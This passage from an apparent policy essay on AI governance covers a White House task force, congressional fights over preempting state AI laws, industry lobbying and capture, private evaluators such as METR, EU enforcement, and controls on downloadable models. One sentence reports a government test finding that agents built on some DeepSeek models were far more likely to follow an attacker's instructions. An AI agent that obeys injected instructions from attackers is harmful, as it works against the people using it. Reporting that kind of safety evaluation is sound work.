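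The task force has until mid-February 2027, 120 days in all, to report. At its first official meeting, it commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Sacks, who co-chairs that council, also takes part in the task force as an outside participant. He may have useful things to say about the costs of regulation, but he has already publicly opposed compulsory review.

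### Congress and the states

Binding rules for American frontier developers come mostly from the states, and federal officials have repeatedly tried to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order against such laws, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A president cannot repeal a state's law, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of withholding federal funds. California's SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order.

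Congress could override state laws on AI development for three years by passing the FRONTIER Act, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. Even a strong standard would achieve little if the agency enforcing it had as few experts as CAISI.

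The Congress elected in November 2026 will have Democratic majorities, but the parties had still not agreed on overriding state law or on what a final bill should include, WPXI reported after the vote. Even a short bill can be hard to pass. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to approve an AI Safety Board that would see new models at least 45 days before release, but Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill. He said the bill gave the board too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

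Congress has often been slow to regulate technology. In 2024, a bipartisan Senate group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little followed. Yet Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) quotes Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 also followed crises. A serious AI accident would probably make a strong law much more likely, but if Congress waits for one, the law may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

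### Is private governance a way to avoid capture?

AI companies can spend heavily to influence lawmakers. Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, more than twice CAISI's annual appropriation, though much of it concerned subjects other than AI. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

AI companies and their investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group on the other side. Rival donors make it harder for one company to dominate Congress, although either side might still get rules that suit it.

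Spending does not prove influence. The government's review was shortened from 90 days to 30 after the reported calls from industry leaders, which is better evidence, but it does not show what Trump would have done without those calls.

People also move between companies and government. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led OpenAI's alignment work, and Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, later joined Anthropic. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz. As with private auditors, waiting periods before officials take company jobs seem better than a ban on hiring from the industry. But waiting periods would also make government work less attractive.

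Governments can also come to rely on the companies' resources. OpenAI and Anthropic will give a British biosecurity program up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. That is more than the £120 million of new money for AISI. The credits do not go to AISI, but ministers might still find it awkward to confront the companies providing them.

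Some people see private governance as a way to avoid regulatory capture, since there is no single agency for companies to take over. Critics answer that a company that writes its own rules has no need to capture a regulator. The critics are right about company self-regulation and about the White House accord, under which each developer hires its own auditor.

Private verifiers are a harder case when a public body has to license them. The discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act would have given that job to CAISI. If companies or politicians captured CAISI, it could license lenient verifiers and reject strict ones, and private verification would then fail for the same reason as public regulation.

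Private evaluators can still protect the public when politicians interfere with an agency. METR kept publishing reports on frontier developers after the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own. America's private fertility registry likewise kept releasing data after the government dismissed the CDC's team. But a developer can end METR's access, and only a public inspector can have a legal right of entry. Having both is safer than relying on either, because findings would be suppressed only if the company and the administration both wanted that.

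### Developers abroad and downloadable models

The EU can investigate OpenAI and Anthropic because the AI Act covers foreign developers that sell in Europe, but the US government may retaliate. After the Commission announced in July 2026 an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. The Commission has to consider that threat before it fines an American AI developer, especially since the United States can also cut off access to the models. The June ban on Mythos and Fable interrupted service for European customers, and European officials had no formal say in it.

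Governments can easily test a foreign model that people can download, because they don't need the developer's permission, but controlling its use is very hard. In 2025, CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. CAISI could warn people about this, but it could not recall the copies. A government could forbid cloud companies to host a dangerous model, which would stop many ordinary businesses from using it, but not a criminal with suitable computers.

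Most private arrangements have little power over companies that do not take part. An industry body of six American developers could not inspect a company in China that refused to join, and a victim who won a lawsuit against that company might never collect the money. An insurer would have no influence over a developer that did not buy insurance.

Certificates can cross borders more easily than laws, because a customer in Brazil can insist on one without waiting for a treaty. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could also hold licenses in several countries. A company's own safety framework can apply everywhere it operates, which gives self-regulation a small advantage. But neither self-regulation nor law can control a copy of a model on a stranger's computer.

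A developer has the most control over a downloadable model before publishing its weights, so testing before release is particularly important. An American law can require this testing for models made by American developers. For models made in China, the United States would need China to enforce a similar rule, and would need a way to check that it did.
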